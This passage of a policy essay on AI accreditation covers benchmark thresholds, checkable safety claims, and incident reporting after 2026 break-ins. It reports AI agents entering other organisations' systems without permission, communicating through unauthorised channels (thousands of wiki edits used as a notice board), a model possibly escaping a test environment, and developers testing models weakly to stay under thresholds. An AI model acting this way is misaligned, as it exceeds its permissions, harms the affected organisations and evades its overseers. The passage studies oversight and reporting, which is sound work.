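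| Process duty | Before each release, the developer must assess which attacks the model could carry out, using at least one test that its strongest model does not already pass, and act on the result. | The developer can use the benchmark | The developer must find or write a harder test |

A fixed limit on a benchmark score is easy to audit, but once new models saturate the benchmark, the committee has to either keep them all off the market or raise the limit. Companies with products to sell will press for a higher limit, and a limit of 99 would restrict almost nobody. If the benchmark instead rewarded models for refusing to help, every developer would pass after saturation, and the certificate would no longer distinguish between them.

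The triggered safeguard holds up better because the protection stays in place. OpenAI already uses this approach under its own safety framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI applies safeguards to match. OpenAI found that none of the models reached "High" in AI self-improvement. But once every model completes 98 break-ins, the benchmark can't identify one that needs still stronger protection.

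A trigger also gives developers a reason to test their models badly. If the trigger had been 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have scored below it with the Standard harness and above it with the adapter. The requirement should therefore use the highest score from several listed setups, including one the auditor chooses.

The wording of the process duty can stay the same after a test is saturated, but the auditor loses a common measure for comparing developers. One developer might hire experts to build a realistic hospital network, while another writes a puzzle that its model happens to fail. Both would meet the requirement as written. An auditor can easily confirm that a model fails a test, but needs expertise to judge whether the test is relevant to hospitals.

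A standard could combine the last two forms. The process duty would require a new test when the old one saturates. Until that test was ready, any model above the old threshold would need the strongest safeguards in the standard. This would not burden small developers much, since a weak model would still score below 50 on the old test. The burden would fall on developers whose strong models turned out less dangerous than the committee feared, and they would have a reason to help write the new test.

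Renewing the tests regularly, such as on the quarterly schedule Hassabis proposes, would shorten the wait. The standards body should run several models on both the old and new tests before switching, because METR's estimates moved by as much as 57% when its tasks changed. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a model had become more dangerous or the test had become easier.

### Safety claims that others can check

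Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. Researchers may publish the code, data and test set behind an ordinary machine-learning result. But when a developer announces that outside testers found its model gives no significant help with making biological weapons, it almost never publishes the testing protocol or explains how it chose the threshold.

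To check a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", another tester would need the prompts, the exact model version, the scoring rules and the instructions given to whoever judged the answers. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

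One proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list each safety claim with its scope and the evidence needed to check it. That evidence would be public by default. If publishing it would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it instead, and the claim could carry strong but qualified weight. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could mention the result as context but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release.

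This last rule would suit accreditation because it links the strength of a claim to the access outsiders had. But the proposal applies only to conference papers, and a developer can justify a release in its own report without submitting anything to NeurIPS. An accreditor would have to adopt the rule separately and refuse to rely on a safety claim that nobody outside the company could check.

A reproducible test can still be invalid, since two laboratories could run the same faulty coding tasks and get the same misleading score. Publishing a test in full can also spoil it, because developers may train on the questions, by accident or on purpose. Controlled review is a compromise that lets approved testers repeat the work and look for errors while the questions stay secret.

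### Whether to wait for better measures

Given these failures, one could argue that accreditation should wait. A certificate based on a poor measure may be worse than none, because customers and governments could relax when they see it. Companies would also train their models to do well on the measure, and those that had paid to pass it would resist a better one. Britain's government has decided not to accredit AI assurance firms yet.

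Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, agree with much of this diagnosis. In their view, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and a one-time certificate fails when the system keeps changing. But they don't think these problems justify delay. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, state plainly that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and make the new body responsible for regularly revising its methods.

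The need for better measures strengthens their case, because AI developers hold most of the relevant data and have little reason to collect it in a common form unless someone requires it. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing to create a system for updating standards based on real-world outcomes. They also want auditors to define their own metrics instead of only confirming results on tests the company chose.

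Delay is also risky because developers will keep releasing models while researchers improve the tests, and measures designed for today's models might be out of date before anyone agrees on them.

But audits can improve measurement only if the data leave the company, and recent experience is discouraging. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 assessing how much AI was accelerating its research. They concluded that development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

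That concern is legitimate, but it leaves other researchers unable to test the conclusion or reuse the method. METR's evaluation of Sol had a similar limit. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions. METR cautions the public not to treat the work as formal oversight.

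Accreditation could start now if its certificates made modest claims and its contracts required useful records. For each test, an auditor could record the model version, the harness, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and how cheating was treated, then send the results to the standards body in confidence. The developer could ask for trade secrets to be left out of public reports but could not remove them from the body's copy. After several rounds of audits, the body could see which results were stable between testers and which changed with the setup, and only then propose a pass mark for the stable ones. If developers could withhold the underlying results, the body might be no better able to set a pass mark after several years of audits than it is today. OpenAI has said that AI labs should have to track and publicly report indicators of AI-driven research acceleration, so at least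 one developer accepts compulsory reporting in principle.

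## Incident reports as feedback to AI standards

When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, California and the European Union already required AI developers to report serious incidents. The break-ins are an early test of whether operators' feedback reaches the people who write the rules. Regulators heard about some incidents quickly, but about at least one only after outside researchers had found it.

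### How long disclosure took

The delays below run from the start of each incident. Where only the month is public, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Developer and affected party | Incident | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in on 16 July | 5 days |
| | | OpenAI names its own models on 21 July | 10 days |
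| | | OpenAI publishes its full report on 26 August | 46 days |
| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare | 18 June | The government learns of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI, the German website DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Public by 7 September | Up to 119 days |
| OpenAI, the software registry RubyGems | May | Outside researchers publish on 11 September | 103 to 133 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic discloses the breaches on 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
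| Google | A test in May | Google confirms it in September | 93 to 152 days |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Its August report revealed that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The revision cycle therefore began weeks before 11 July, at a time when only OpenAI could have acted on the evidence.

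Outsiders also brought the DseWiki and RubyGems cases to light. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to DseWiki by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site as a notice board. In the RubyGems case, researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports OpenAI's reply that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The basic facts were still in dispute four months after the event.

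An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out for 84 days, and until then it had no reason to check its other systems for similar access.

### Who received the reports

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

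Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case to the Commission. The Commission confirmed in early September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, and ABC Color linked that report to DseWiki. Later that month, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesperson did not identify the incident in his quoted remarks, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report. The report is not public, so outsiders cannot check which incident it covers.

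There is no public sign that any of the three developers sent an incident report to ISO or another body that writes AI standards. The AI Office comes closest to feeding incident reports back into standards, since it receives reports and is also responsible for encouraging reviews of the EU code of practice.

### Which texts changed

OpenAI changed its own rules first. On 16 September, 58 days after it traced the Hugging Face attack, the company announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster. It wants the criteria to be useful to other developers too, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework. The 58 days were short compared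 with ISO's 36 months. Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a similar reporting rule after their incidents.

No law appears to have changed because of these incidents. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August under a timetable set before they occurred. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The requests that made headlines, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. In Australia, the government is finalising national AI standards and plans legislation for 2027, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, so the Medicare case could still influence both.

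So far, the incidents have led only to promises to write shared standards. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", agreeing to give early warnings, report on their systems and develop common technical standards. BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. The White House accord also leaves the standards to be written later.

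### Four channels for reports

| Channel | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Act protects confidential information, including trade secrets |
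| Frontier Model Forum | None | Other member companies | Confidential, with limits on how members use the information |
| Registry proposed by scientists | Not yet set | A new international body | Eventually public |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, sets short deadlines but defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic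 risk is materially higher.

Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face attack, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents communicated through unauthorised channels, but lawyers could argue over whether that was deception and whether it raised the risk of catastrophe. California's reporting duty might therefore not cover an incident serious enough to make a company rewrite its rules.

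Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It need not review the definition of a critical safety incident. Incident reports also don't have to contain much that a standards committee could use. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it need not cover the cause.

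In Europe, the code of practice sets firmer deadlines for its signatories than the Act does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as to health or property. As in California, each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still report months after the incident.

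The Act's scope is also uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model used only internally, although Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Rules written for models on the market would probably be harder to apply to an attack by unreleased models alone.

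The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve tests or internal policies. The Forum reports in its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that it has used the agreement to develop practice documents and test datasets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

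Of the existing channels, this is the clearest case of operators' reports contributing to a shared text. But the text is guidance that no auditor enforces, and outsiders cannot tell which report led to which recommendation. Businesses that deploy the models are party to the agreement only if they also belong to the Forum.

### The scientists' registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containing these models and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The same organisation would receive the reports and write the requirements, much as INPO does for nuclear plants. If the registry showed that several developers' models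 had escaped in similar ways, the body could change its containment standard without waiting for a company to propose the change.

Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, compared the idea to independent investigations of air accidents, UA.News reports. An accident investigator finds out what happened instead of relying on the operator's account, which a registry alone would not do. The body would need staff and legal access to investigate in this way.

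Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. He may be right, but that would not weaken the case for a registry, since engineering failures are the faults a written standard can most easily correct. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, objects because she considers the AI Act sufficient. The doubts about RubyGems and unreleased models make that hard to accept without clearer guidance on what companies must report.

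### Confidential or public

Companies report more freely when a report cannot be used against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information-sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or damage to their competitive position. It wants compulsory reports to be narrowly defined and near misses to go through voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they benefit from narrow duties. But INPO reached a similar view about candour, and there is reason to think the fear is real. According to Latham & Watkins, European fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Chatzitheodorou, in *Four clocks, one incident*, warns that authorities may judge a company's later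 filings against its first. Given that risk, company lawyers will probably advise engineers to write less.

The Commission has tried to reduce this fear by making clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Lawmakers can also make failing to report more expensive than reporting. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only a weak incentive, because it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and so amounts to less than 0.2% of their revenue for a year.

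Keeping incident reports secret also prevents outsiders from correcting them. After the Hugging Face attack, several of the organisations involved revised their public accounts. OpenAI, for example, added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such dated corrections are a strength of public reporting because they preserve what each organisation knew and when. If the first accounts had gone only to a regulator, the same mistakes could have ended up in a standard.

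The two kinds of report can be combined. A developer could send a confidential notice within days, then send a full analysis of the cause to the regulator and the standards body. It could publish a dated summary once the affected organisations had fixed the weakness. The regulator, rather than the developer, should decide what to remove from the summary. Anonymity would offer little protection because, with so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which one was involved. This problem will arise with California's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027.

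### What incident counts leave out

Four of the six cases in the table involve OpenAI. That could mean that its agents misbehave more often, that it runs more of them, or that researchers have looked harder for their traces. The count alone is not enough to tell which.

Suppose developer A has 10 incidents in a year and reports 8, while developer B has 40 and reports 4. B appears twice as safe as A but has four times as many incidents. The same problem affects trends. If reports double from one year to the next, incidents may have doubled, or companies may have started reporting 80% of them instead of 40%.

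Incident counts also depend on the unit used. DseWiki could count as one incident, 3,103 misbehaving agents or 14,666 unwanted edits. The AI Act doesn't settle this because it defines "serious incident" but not "incident", as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. Public databases cover a much wider range of events. The AI Incident Database recorded 253 incidents in 2024, according to Cuthbertson's *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*. Its entries range from a worker killed by a factory robot to a biased recruiting tool, so the total is a poor measure of how well frontier developers contain their agents.

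Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing cases by comparing two independent lists:

Estimated total = (incidents on list 1 × incidents on list 2) ÷ incidents on both

If developers reported 20 incidents, outside researchers found ten, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 incidents, of which 15 would be on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Dramatic break-ins probably draw attention from both developers and researchers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With so few known cases in 2026, the result would be little better than a guess, but a registry that recorded who found each incident first would make the calculation possible later.
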